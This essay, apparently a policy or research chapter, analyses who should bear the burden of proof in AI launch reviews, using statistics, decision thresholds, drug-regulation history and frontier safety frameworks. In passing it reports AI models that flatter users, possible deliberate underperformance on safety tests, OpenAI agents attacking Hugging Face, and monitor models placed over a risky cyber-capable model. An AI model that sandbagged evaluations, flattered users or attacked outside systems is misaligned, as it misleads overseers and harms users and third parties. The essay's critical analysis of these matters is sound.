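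The rule of three also works only for harms that would hardly ever happen without the product. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, they could have concluded that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a group, so they added a comparison group of patients who did not take the drug. Chatbot users, too, stop taking medication and have mental health crises for reasons unrelated to an update, so a developer has to compare the rates under the new and old versions.

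That takes many more users. Suppose that in a given week the current model encourages 1.0 in every 1,000 users to do something dangerous, and the update would raise this to 1.5. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of users needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

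Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.0010 and 0.0015, n is about 78,000. With only 10,000 users in each arm, the developer would expect 10 cases under the old version and 15 under the new one. The power would be about 17%, so the test would miss a 50% rise in the harm about five times out of six. After release, that rise would affect 250,000 more people every week.

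Rates this low are realistic. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000. They counted conversations rather than users, and did not measure actual harm. Still, their method lets a developer look for rare problems at this scale without staff reading users' private chats.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 156,000 for the two arms, which is about 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. The main drawback is that an A/B test of a suspected harm means releasing the new version to some users. In this example, the new version would encourage about 39 more people in its arm to do something dangerous than the old one would have. That may be acceptable if the alternative is a full release that does the same to 250,000 people a week, but not for a harm that could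 kill, when the developer could look for it first with simulated users. OpenAI has not published how many people were in its April test.

### Making the test rule out harm

In an ordinary test, the analyst assumes that the two versions are equally harmful and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. A small test rarely produces data that clear, so it will probably find "no significant difference" whether or not the update is more harmful. Reviewers who treat that result as clearance are in effect requiring objectors to prove harm, and they give the team that wants to launch a reason to keep its tests small.

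Non-inferiority testing starts by assuming that the new version is worse than the old one by at least a stated amount, called the margin. The launch side needs data that contradict this assumption. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music company Spotify uses this method. Spotify recommends releasing a change only if it improves at least one measure it was meant to improve and passes a non-inferiority test on every "guardrail" measure. For example, a change meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening by more than the margin. Spotify also checks whether any measure, such as the share of users whose app crashes, has become significantly worse, and whether the experiment ran properly.

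The two kinds of test can give opposite results on the same data. Suppose the developer sets a margin of 0.5 extra cases per 1,000 users and tests 10,000 users in each arm, and 10 people in each arm are harmed. An ordinary test finds no evidence that the new version is worse, so the update ships. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to almost 0.9 extra cases per 1,000, so if the launch side must rule out a rise of 0.5, the update waits. If the two versions really are equally harmful, the launch side needs about 63,000 users in each arm for an 80% chance of passing.

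The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, so small tests now count against them. The confidence level sets the standard of proof. Under such a rule, the uncertain A/B result on emotional reliance would have been a reason to hold back GPT-5.1 Instant.

The drawback is that safe updates can fail. If a developer has ten guardrails, and a harmless update has an independent 80% chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues show that because the update has to pass every guardrail test, the developer can leave each test's significance level unchanged but must raise its power. A 98% chance of passing each of the ten guardrails would keep the chance of passing them all at 80% or more. In the example above, that would take about 129,000 users in each arm.

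Someone also has to choose the margin. A margin of 0.5 per 1,000 accepts that up to 250,000 more people a week might be harmed. That is uncomfortable to state in a launch document, but an ordinary test of 10,000 users per arm accepts a larger possible increase without anyone having to state it. The right margin depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The developer should set it before seeing the results, so that people who favor launching can't choose a margin the update has already met.

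A guardrail also has to measure the harm. A flattering update would easily pass a non-inferiority test on thumbs-up ratings.

### What a vague warning is worth

An A/B test often has no guardrail metric for the problem when a tester first says that a model feels wrong. Reviewers then have to combine a vague warning with an A/B result that measured something else. They can do this with Bayes' rule, which starts with the probability of harm before the evidence and adjusts it according to how much more often that evidence appears with harmful updates than with harmless ones.

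Suppose 5% of updates are harmful, and testers flag 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that 90% of harmful updates and 80% of harmless ones win their A/B tests, because a harmful update may please users through flattery. These invented numbers give the following counts for every 1,000 updates.

| Updates | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
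| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by testers | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Flagged by testers and winning the A/B test | 27 | 76 | 26% |

The flag raises the probability of harm almost fivefold, though most flagged updates are harmless, as in the earlier example of uneasy testers. The A/B win raises that probability only slightly. Reviewers who launch the update because of the win are giving weak evidence more weight than the stronger evidence from the flag.

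The calculation is easier to check in odds. The odds of harm start at 1 to 19. The flag is six times as common among harmful updates (60% against 10%), which raises the odds to 6 to 19. The win is 1.125 times as common among them (90% against 80%), which raises the odds to 6.75 to 19, a 26% probability of harm. Each of these factors is called a likelihood ratio.

The figures for the A/B test may be wrong. If heavy flattery puts users off, as Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest, a harmful update might win only 60% of the time, and the probability of harm after a flag and a win would be 19%. A win would cancel the flag and return the probability to 5% only if harmless updates won six times as often as harmful ones, for example 80% of the time against 13%. None of the experiments on sycophancy suggests that users' approval separates good models from bad ones nearly that well.

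The last row of the table also assumes that among harmful updates, and among harmless ones, flagged updates are as likely to win as unflagged ones. That may be false. If testers and users dislike the same harmless quirks, only half of the flagged harmless updates might win, and the probability of harm after a win would be 36%. If testers flag harmless updates mainly for gushing, which users enjoy, 95% of those flagged might win, and the probability would be 23%. In either case, the win raises the probability of harm or leaves it close to its value after the flag.

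Independence matters more when several testers object. A second independent flag would raise the probability from 24% to 65%. If the second tester objected only after hearing the first, the second flag would add much less. A developer should therefore collect testers' judgments before the testers talk to each other.

### Measuring the testers

Doctors have studied how far to trust this kind of unease. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* examined general practitioners' gut feelings and found that a "sense of alarm" about a patient had a likelihood ratio of 2.8 for cancer or other serious disease. The reported probability of such disease rose from 8.4% to 18.4% when the doctor had a sense of alarm, although applying Bayes' rule to the 8.4% and the likelihood ratio gives about 20%. If testers' unease were as informative as these doctors', it would raise the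 probability that an update is harmful from 5% to about 13%, roughly half the figure in the invented example. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, a meta-analysis, found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high when the doctor had a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9).

Results vary with the setting. *The necessary shift from diagnostic to prognostic research* describes a study in which general practitioners' gut feelings predicted 82% of serious heart and lung disease among 320 patients with chest pain. When researchers repeated the study in a hospital emergency department, gut feelings were much less useful, perhaps because the doctors there were young and less experienced.

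False alarms can also be a burden. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors that delay hospital care for seriously ill children covers two studies of gut feeling. In one, acting on gut feeling could have caught two of six missed cases, but with 44 false alarms. In the other, gut feeling did not significantly predict serious infection.

A developer can't use these numbers for its own testers, because doctors see many patients and often learn what was wrong with them, while testers see few launches and may never learn whether an update they disliked hurt anyone. The developer has to measure the share of harmful updates its testers flag (their hit rate) and the share of harmless updates they flag (their false-alarm rate).

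The simplest way is to keep records. Testers would write down a verdict on every candidate before seeing any scores, and staff who had not seen the verdicts would later judge whether the candidate was harmful. The records would have to include updates that the company held back because of a flag, or the company would never find out which of those flags were false alarms. Records build up slowly. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If 5% of updates are harmful, that rate would produce about one harmful update every four years. Candidates that never reach users would add cases.

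Planting faults is faster. The experiments on sycophancy show that researchers can make a model flatter users by changing only its instructions. A developer could prepare 40 faulty versions and 40 sound ones, mix them and ask testers to flag any that seem wrong. If they flagged 24 of the faulty versions and 4 of the sound ones, the rates would match the 60% and 10% in the example. But with so few versions, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, and the true false-alarm rate from 4% to 23%. If the true rates were 45% and 23%, a flag would raise the probability of harm from 5% to only about 9%.

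This method probably overstates the testers' skill, because planted faults may be easier to spot than accidental ones and testers who know faults are present will look harder. The developer would still have to estimate how often its real updates are harmful, since the result depends as much on the 5% starting point as on the testers' skill.

The same planted versions would show how often a sycophantic model wins an A/B test. No developer seems to have published that figure. Giving ordinary customers a version with a known fault would be hard to justify, so the developer could recruit paid volunteers, as Ibrahim et al. and Naveed and Fain did.

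## How the costs of error set the standard of proof

A chair who thinks a flagged update is 26% likely to be harmful still has to decide whether 26% is enough to hold it. More evidence about the update can change the figure, but it cannot show how high the figure must be to justify a hold. That depends on how bad it would be to launch a harmful update compared with holding back a harmless one.

### The threshold

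Let H be the cost of launching a harmful update, D the cost of holding back a harmless one, and p the probability that the update is harmful. Launching loses H with probability p, so its expected loss is pH. Holding loses D only if the update was harmless after all, so its expected loss is (1 − p)D. Holding is better when

pH > (1 − p)D

which rearranges to

p > D / (D + H)

The right-hand side is the standard of proof that minimizes expected losses. Each standard a review might set for an objector is therefore right only for a particular ratio of costs.

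| Probability of harm needed for a hold | Costs for which it is the right standard |
|---|---|
| 95% | A needless hold costs 19 times as much as a harmful launch |
| 50% | The two mistakes cost the same |
| 26% | A harmful launch costs about 2.8 times as much as a needless hold |
| 9% | A harmful launch costs 10 times as much |
| 1% | A harmful launch costs 99 times as much |

A chair who requires an objector to be 95% certain of harm is treating delay as 19 times as bad as harm. Few people would defend that ratio for a chat assistant that may encourage users to stop taking their medication, when the alternative is to keep the old version for another week. If the probability of harm is 26%, holding the launch is right when the harm (H) is more than about 2.8 times as bad as the delay (D).

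Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, derived an equivalent rule for courts dealing with suspected chemical hazards. In his example, 10 million women take a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and each gets relief worth $30, or $300 million in total. If the drug causes birth defects, 1,000 victims each suffer a loss of $1 million. Taking a harmless drug off the market therefore loses $300 million, while leaving a harmful one on sale loses $700 million, which is the $1 billion in injuries minus the $300 million in relief. Under this rule, a court should find the manufacturer liable if the probability of harm exceeds 300 / (300 + 700), or 30%. At a probability of 45%, it should find the manufacturer liable even though the drug is probably harmless, because the ruling will affect whether companies sell drugs with similar evidence against them.

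The same reasoning applies to Challenger. Statisticians later estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at the launch temperature and about 2% at 60°F. Waiting for 60°F weather would have cut that risk by about 11 percentage points, so waiting was worthwhile if losing the crew and the shuttle was more than about nine times as bad as the delay.

The 95% figure usually comes from statistics, where researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* argues that fixed significance levels are generally inconsistent with both existing and optimal legal standards of proof. The convention stays the same whether the suspected harm is a death or an irritating tone. A significant result also doesn't mean that harm is 95% probable, because the test doesn't account for how common harmful updates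 are.

A review that uses the right threshold can look overcautious to someone who only counts its mistakes. Page imagines a court applying his 30% threshold to 1,000 cases. The court puts the probability of harm at 10% in 300 cases, 40% in 500 and 80% in 200, and rules against the product in the last two groups. It should expect to condemn 340 harmless products and clear 30 harmful ones. On Page's costs, these errors come to $123 billion. A court that required a probability above 50% would make fewer errors but lose $173 billion.

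Reviewers may also be unsure of the probability itself. Suppose H is 19 times D, so the threshold is 5%, and the reviewers are 60% confident that the risk is 1% and 40% confident that it is 20%. They think the risk is probably below the threshold, but their average estimate is 8.6%, and Page shows that expected cost depends on the average. Asking whether the risk is probably acceptable is therefore too lax when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit.

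### A short hold for a test

The formula so far compares launching with cancelling, but a developer can often hold an update briefly and investigate. Suppose that H is 10, D is 1, and a targeted test would cost 0.2, including the delay while it runs. Assume also that the test is conclusive, so the developer launches if the update is harmless and cancels if it is harmful. At a 26% probability of harm, the expected losses are:

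- launch now: 0.26 × 10 = 2.6
- cancel: 0.74 × 1 = 0.74
- test first: 0.2

Testing is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 2% and 80%. Below that range it is better to launch at once, and above it to cancel at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a similar pair of thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and order a test only in between.

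With these costs, an objector can justify a short test by showing that the probability of harm is above 2%, even if the update is probably harmless. The Columbia engineers who wanted pictures of the wing were asking for a similar test that needed few resources, but their managers demanded far stronger evidence for it.

Real tests make mistakes. If the test misses one in five harmful updates and wrongly fails one in ten harmless ones, the expected loss from testing rises from 0.2 to 0.79, slightly more than from cancelling. If it misses only one in twenty harmful updates, the loss is 0.40. A test designed quickly to clear an update by Thursday may therefore be worse than dropping the update. If the developer would launch whatever the result, testing only adds to the expected loss.

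### Rollback and published weights

A developer that can withdraw an update limits the damage from a mistaken launch. Suppose a harmful update does one unit of damage a day and a needless hold does one unit in total. If the update would stay in place for two months, H is 60 and the threshold is under 2%. If the developer would notice the fault and restore the old version within four days, H is 4 and the threshold is 20%. A chair who put the probability of harm at 10% should hold the update in the first case and launch it in the second.

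A rollback prevents more harm the sooner the developer notices the problem. Users exposed the fault in the GPT-4o update within days, but a less obvious one might go unnoticed for a month, and the threshold would then be about 3%. A possible irreversible injury should count in full in H however fast the developer can act, because a rollback cannot undo it.

Developers cannot reverse some releases. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model independently of its developer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, adds a one-time cost for publishing the weights because nobody can recall the copies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly allows for the expected harm from published weights to exceed the harm from the same model on a developer's servers,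 since users can retrain the published model and remove its protections.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight model in years, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Sam Altman wrote, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, later that year. Commey reports that the company first tested it under adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining a model as a malicious user might. A higher H was enough to justify the delay, even if OpenAI thought the model no more likely to be harmful than an ordinary update.

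Developers can sometimes take the irreversible step last. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, began offering its Kimi K3 model on its own servers eleven days before it published the weights in July 2026. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Such an interval lowers H only if the developer uses it to look for problems, and eleven days may be too short to find a harm that develops slowly.

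### The case for leaving the burden on objectors

One good argument for making objectors prove harm is that no amount of testing can show that a model will never hurt anyone. Even if none of the 10,000 users in a trial came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 10,000, and a critic can always name a danger that nobody has tested for. An objector needs only one convincing example, so it seems fair to ask for one.

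Objections also take much less effort to make than to answer. Suppose that ten people can each stop a release, and that each wrongly objects to one harmless update in ten. If they judge independently, about 65% of harmless updates will meet at least one objection. A developer that had to resolve every doubt before launching would release very little, and anyone with a grudge could hold up a rival team.

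Delaying a launch also harms people. A better model may give sounder medical answers or repair a security flaw, and the people it would have helped rarely know that a launch review deprived them of it. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one. If sophisticated attackers can steal or buy a substitute, the delay mainly affects small organisations that need the model for defence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves.

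Finally, requiring everyone to bring measurements protects a review against taste and office politics. Experienced testers may dislike a new model because they are used to the old one, and a senior person's unease tends to count for more than a junior person's, whether or not it is better founded. With measurements required, a new employee can contradict a vice president, and nobody can present a preference about style as a safety concern.

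These arguments work best against a review that requires the launch side to be certain. The launch side doesn't have to prove a negative if it only needs to show that the probability of harm is below the threshold. Nor does every objection have to stop a release. An objection from a tester who often raises false alarms is weak evidence and should barely change the estimate. Where a test can settle the matter, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. Under the figures used above, fifty unnecessary tests are as bad as one harmful launch.

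The argument for requiring numbers is stronger, since people do pass off preferences as principles. But measurements keep politics out only if they measure what the objector is worried about. If they measure something else, whoever chose them has already influenced the result. OpenAI, for example, could not tell from daily return rates whether flattery was doing harm.

In some reviews, though, the objector should face a high standard. Suppose an update closes a security hole that criminals are already exploiting, and a tester objects that its answers sound curt. If wrongly delaying the update would do four times as much harm as wrongly launching it, the developer should hold it only if the tester is more than 80% likely to have found a real fault. Requiring proof of harm makes sense when the feared harm is small and easy to reverse and waiting is dangerous.

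### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental policymakers have argued about the burden of proof for decades, usually under the name of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This means objectors can't be required to prove harm with certainty, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and puts the burden on whoever proposes the risky activity.

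In the best-known criticism of the strong version, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a rule against risky steps forbids both. He thinks people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses from the status quo more strongly than forgone gains, and they may fix on a frightening outcome without asking how likely it is. In a launch review, a person who says "better safe than sorry" may be thinking of users the new model could harm and forgetting users the old one is already failing.

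AI companies' allies use a blunter version of the argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as saying that a proposed Californian safety law would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Sunstein accepts that a low probability of disaster can justify expensive precautions, such as spending to prevent terrorism. He rejects only the idea that we can decide what to do by precaution alone.

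Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that critics have attacked an exaggerated version of the principle. He defines the strong principle as a presumption in favour of regulating serious threats, which the proponent of an activity can overcome by showing that its benefits outweigh its costs. The principle therefore still takes account of trade-offs, but the proponent has to do the analysis. Sachs concedes that the principle should not govern every risk.

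His strongest evidence is the lack of safety data under the American chemicals law of 1976. The government had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance, and the law required no routine risk assessment. Sachs found in 2011 that basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as cookware and toys. A company that had to show its product was safe would have a reason to produce the data. This matters more in an AI launch review than in most arguments about regulation, because the launch side controls the model, the test users and the staff time. An objector who has to prove harm may never get the evidence, as happened with the O-ring temperatures before the Challenger launch.

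Sunstein is right that "avoid risk" cannot settle a launch review, but his criticism doesn't apply to the threshold formula, which counts the cost of delay as well as the cost of harm. It does apply to the way developers often use proof of harm. A chair who demands near-certainty from an objector also considers only one kind of risk, because a missed release date is more vivid than a hypothetical injured user. Hrudey and Leiss (2003) argue in *Risk management and precaution* that evidence about hazards will inevitably produce both false alarms and misses, so the difficulty lies in deciding how precautionary to be.

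### Who estimates the costs

The formula cannot settle that decision when reviewers disagree about H and D. If the probability of harm is 26%, the formula favors a launch when H is twice D (a threshold of 33%) and a hold when H is twenty times D (a threshold of about 5%). Reasonable people could easily differ by that much. When Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the harm that AI adds to cybercrime, they started from an estimate of $500 billion a year for existing damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but had to supply their own illustrative values for how AI changes it. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support a number.

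The arithmetic stops being useful at the extreme. If a harmful launch would be a million times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold for a hold is about one in a million. Neither a tester's unease nor an ordinary test can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one of one in ten thousand. Every objection would then justify a hold, which brings back the paralysis Sunstein described. Sachs thinks the burden should rest on the proponent in just such cases, where nobody knows how grave or frequent the harm might be, and he does not think cost-benefit analysis should be the only test.

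The formula also reduces a decision to two outcomes and two choices. The National Academies criticized Page's analysis for this, noting that chemicals are not simply carcinogenic or harmless and that regulators can choose among many exposure limits. Similarly, an update can be slightly worse for some users and much better for others, and a developer can release it to a few people or add a safeguard.

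Costs also fall on different people. Commey considers a developer that counts its own profit in full but only a share of the harm its model does. Suppose H is 10 and D is 1 for society, but the developer bears the entire cost of delay and a tenth of the harm. The right threshold is 9%, but the developer's is 50%. At 26% it would launch when it should hold, even if its staff reasoned perfectly from the company's point of view. Private incentives can also favour too much caution. Commey notes that keeping a model on its own servers protects a developer's subscription income whether or not the restriction gives defenders extra time.

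Some of what the launch side counts as D is not a loss to society. If a delay sends customers to a competitor, the competitor gains the revenue that the company loses. Page measured the benefit of his drug over the next best treatment, and the same rule applies to an update. During a one-week hold, users keep the old version, so they lose one week of whatever improvement the new version offers. For a small change in a chatbot's personality, that loss is probably very small.

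Adding up harms and benefits also hides who receives which. An update might save millions of people a few seconds each but encourage a handful of vulnerable users to harm themselves. Enough saved time could outweigh the injuries in the total, but many people would still find the update unacceptable.

The people who know most about the cost of delay usually want to launch, and in many companies they also estimate the cost of harm. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study models that can help both attackers and defenders. In its analysis, the developer chooses how long to give defenders exclusive access by weighing their protection against its own cost of waiting. A developer in a hurry will therefore choose a shorter period, even if the defenders need just as much time. One partial remedy is to agree on the ratio of the cost of harm (H) to the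 cost of delay (D) for each kind of harm before any particular update exists, and to include people who have no stake in the release.

If there is no agreed ratio for how much worse a harmful launch is than a needless hold, the chair can work out the ratio that a decision to launch implies. Launching at a 26% probability of harm is justified only if a harmful launch would be less than 2.8 times as bad as a needless hold. Before the update ships, she can ask those who want to launch to formally endorse that claim for the particular harm the tester described.

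## Making the launch side show that the model is safe

For more than sixty years, American law has required a company that wants to sell a new medicine to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market. AI developers have adopted parts of this rule for a few dangers, and drug regulation has a long enough record to show both what the rule prevents and what its drawbacks are.

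### Drug approval since 1962

A 1938 law already required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but the default was still to launch, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were thin. She told the company that its application was incomplete, which kept it from taking effect, and did the same when the company resubmitted it. After reading a British report of nerve damage in people who had taken the drug for months, she also asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company had still not satisfied her in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured more than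 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, some of which it traced to trial samples the company had given to doctors.

Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide harmed unborn children. She could still hold up its approval because the company had to supply the missing data, and because she had a procedural power to stop the drug from being approved by default.

Congress made her position the normal one in 1962. Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, a drug cannot go on sale until the FDA approves it, so the FDA's silence no longer counts as permission. The company must also use "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which usually means at least two trials, to show that the drug works. But it may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA stops it. A company can therefore go ahead by default when the risk falls on a few supervised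 volunteers rather than the whole public.

The FDA does not require proof that a drug will never hurt anyone, and it approves cancer drugs that make most patients ill because the alternative is worse. The rule also misses some harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the drug's maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

The amendments also required the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Of roughly 3,400 products, about 1,000 lacked good evidence that they worked. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades, and the old rule gave companies no reason to find out whether they worked.

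The best-known criticism is that the rule keeps good medicines from patients. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. He saw little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and estimated that the amendments cost patients more than they saved. The same year the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients had received many useful drugs earlier, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". He later estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

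Practolol turned out to damage the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right about the type of drug. Other beta blockers did prevent deaths after heart attacks, and the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981.

Defenders of the amendments replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. That explains part of the drop Peltzman found, but probably not all of it, because Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had fallen faster in the United States than in Britain.

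The lag later shrank without any change in the burden of proof. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that, of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe in the previous decade, about 64% had reached the American market first. So a good part of the delay came from slow reviews, which more funding could speed up. The fees did not shorten the years companies spend running trials.

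### Who must convince whom at the AI companies

A drug company cannot overrule the FDA, but in an AI launch review, the company that wants to launch usually also judges whether it has shown that the model is safe.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how this arrangement spread. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers commit in writing to keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable, and twelve developers now have written policies of this kind. Developers typically test each new model for a short list of dangerous abilities. If the model crosses a threshold, the launch side has to show that the protections around it are good enough.

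At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The group works from two documents. One describes what the model can do. The other lists each way the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the safeguards against it, how well they performed in tests, and the risk that remains. OpenAI says staff should choose a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for every safeguard. Employees may ask to see a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, which gives a would-be objector material on which to base an objection.

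The standard of proof is less clear, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk but OpenAI gives no figure or other test for "sufficiently". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the 2025 version isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff are to write a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level", and an internal governance body judges whether the case is adequate. The versions of Anthropic's policy in force during 2025 left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the trust that helps appoint it. Those versions also committed Anthropic to holding a model back if the required safeguards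 were not ready. The 2026 rewrite turned the requirement for a strong argument that a system is safe into a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own.

At all three companies, the launch side has to convince colleagues, and the people who make the final decision also answer for the company's revenue. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto, and they found phrases such as "may consider" applied even to steps as important as pausing development. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies wrote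 down, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossibly strict criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

The law is beginning to make developers answer to people outside the company. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Because the fines depend on what a developer has promised, a developer is less likely to be fined if its promises are vague.

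In late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a common rule that every developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they wanted shared standards partly to keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. They also suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them, so a company would be demonstrating safety at thresholds whose position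 only it could verify.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

These rules apply only after someone decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI has sometimes counted doubt on that question against the launch side.

In August 2026 OpenAI was developing a model called Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its policy rates a model "Critical" if the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had not established that Astra was at that level, and testing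 was still under way.

The next day OpenAI announced that it was acting on the doubt. It put Astra behind stricter security controls, set other models to monitor its actions and interrupt risky ones, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 18 August OpenAI said that many of these workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that it was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further tests, it believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

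If OpenAI had waited for proof, people would have worked with Astra under looser controls for another 25 days. If the suspicion had been wrong, OpenAI would have interrupted work for some weeks unnecessarily. One confirmed suspicion doesn't show how often such suspicions are false, but the decision looks sound given what the company knew in early August.

There were precedents for putting the burden on the launch side. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model might pose a "High" cyber risk, which settles the preliminary question of whether a model might pose that risk before testing begins.

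The standard still depends on what counts as ruling something out. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If a model might be deliberately underperforming on a test, the company says it should either work around this or assume a high estimate of the true score. Both rules make it harder for the launch side to clear a model with one low result. But the company does not say how small the remaining chance must be, so one reviewer could take "cannot rule out" to mean a 40% chance and another a 2% chance. The chance that should trigger the stricter rules depends on how bad a mistake would be.

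Astra also exposed a gap in the rules for Critical models. The 2025 policy required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level, and the company expected to update the policy before any model reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the policy on 18 August, when Astra may already have been Critical. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest. That may satisfy the policy if the new controls were the missing safeguards, but OpenAI was then deciding which safeguards were adequate while it had a possibly Critical model waiting to be released.

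### Faults outside the tracked risks

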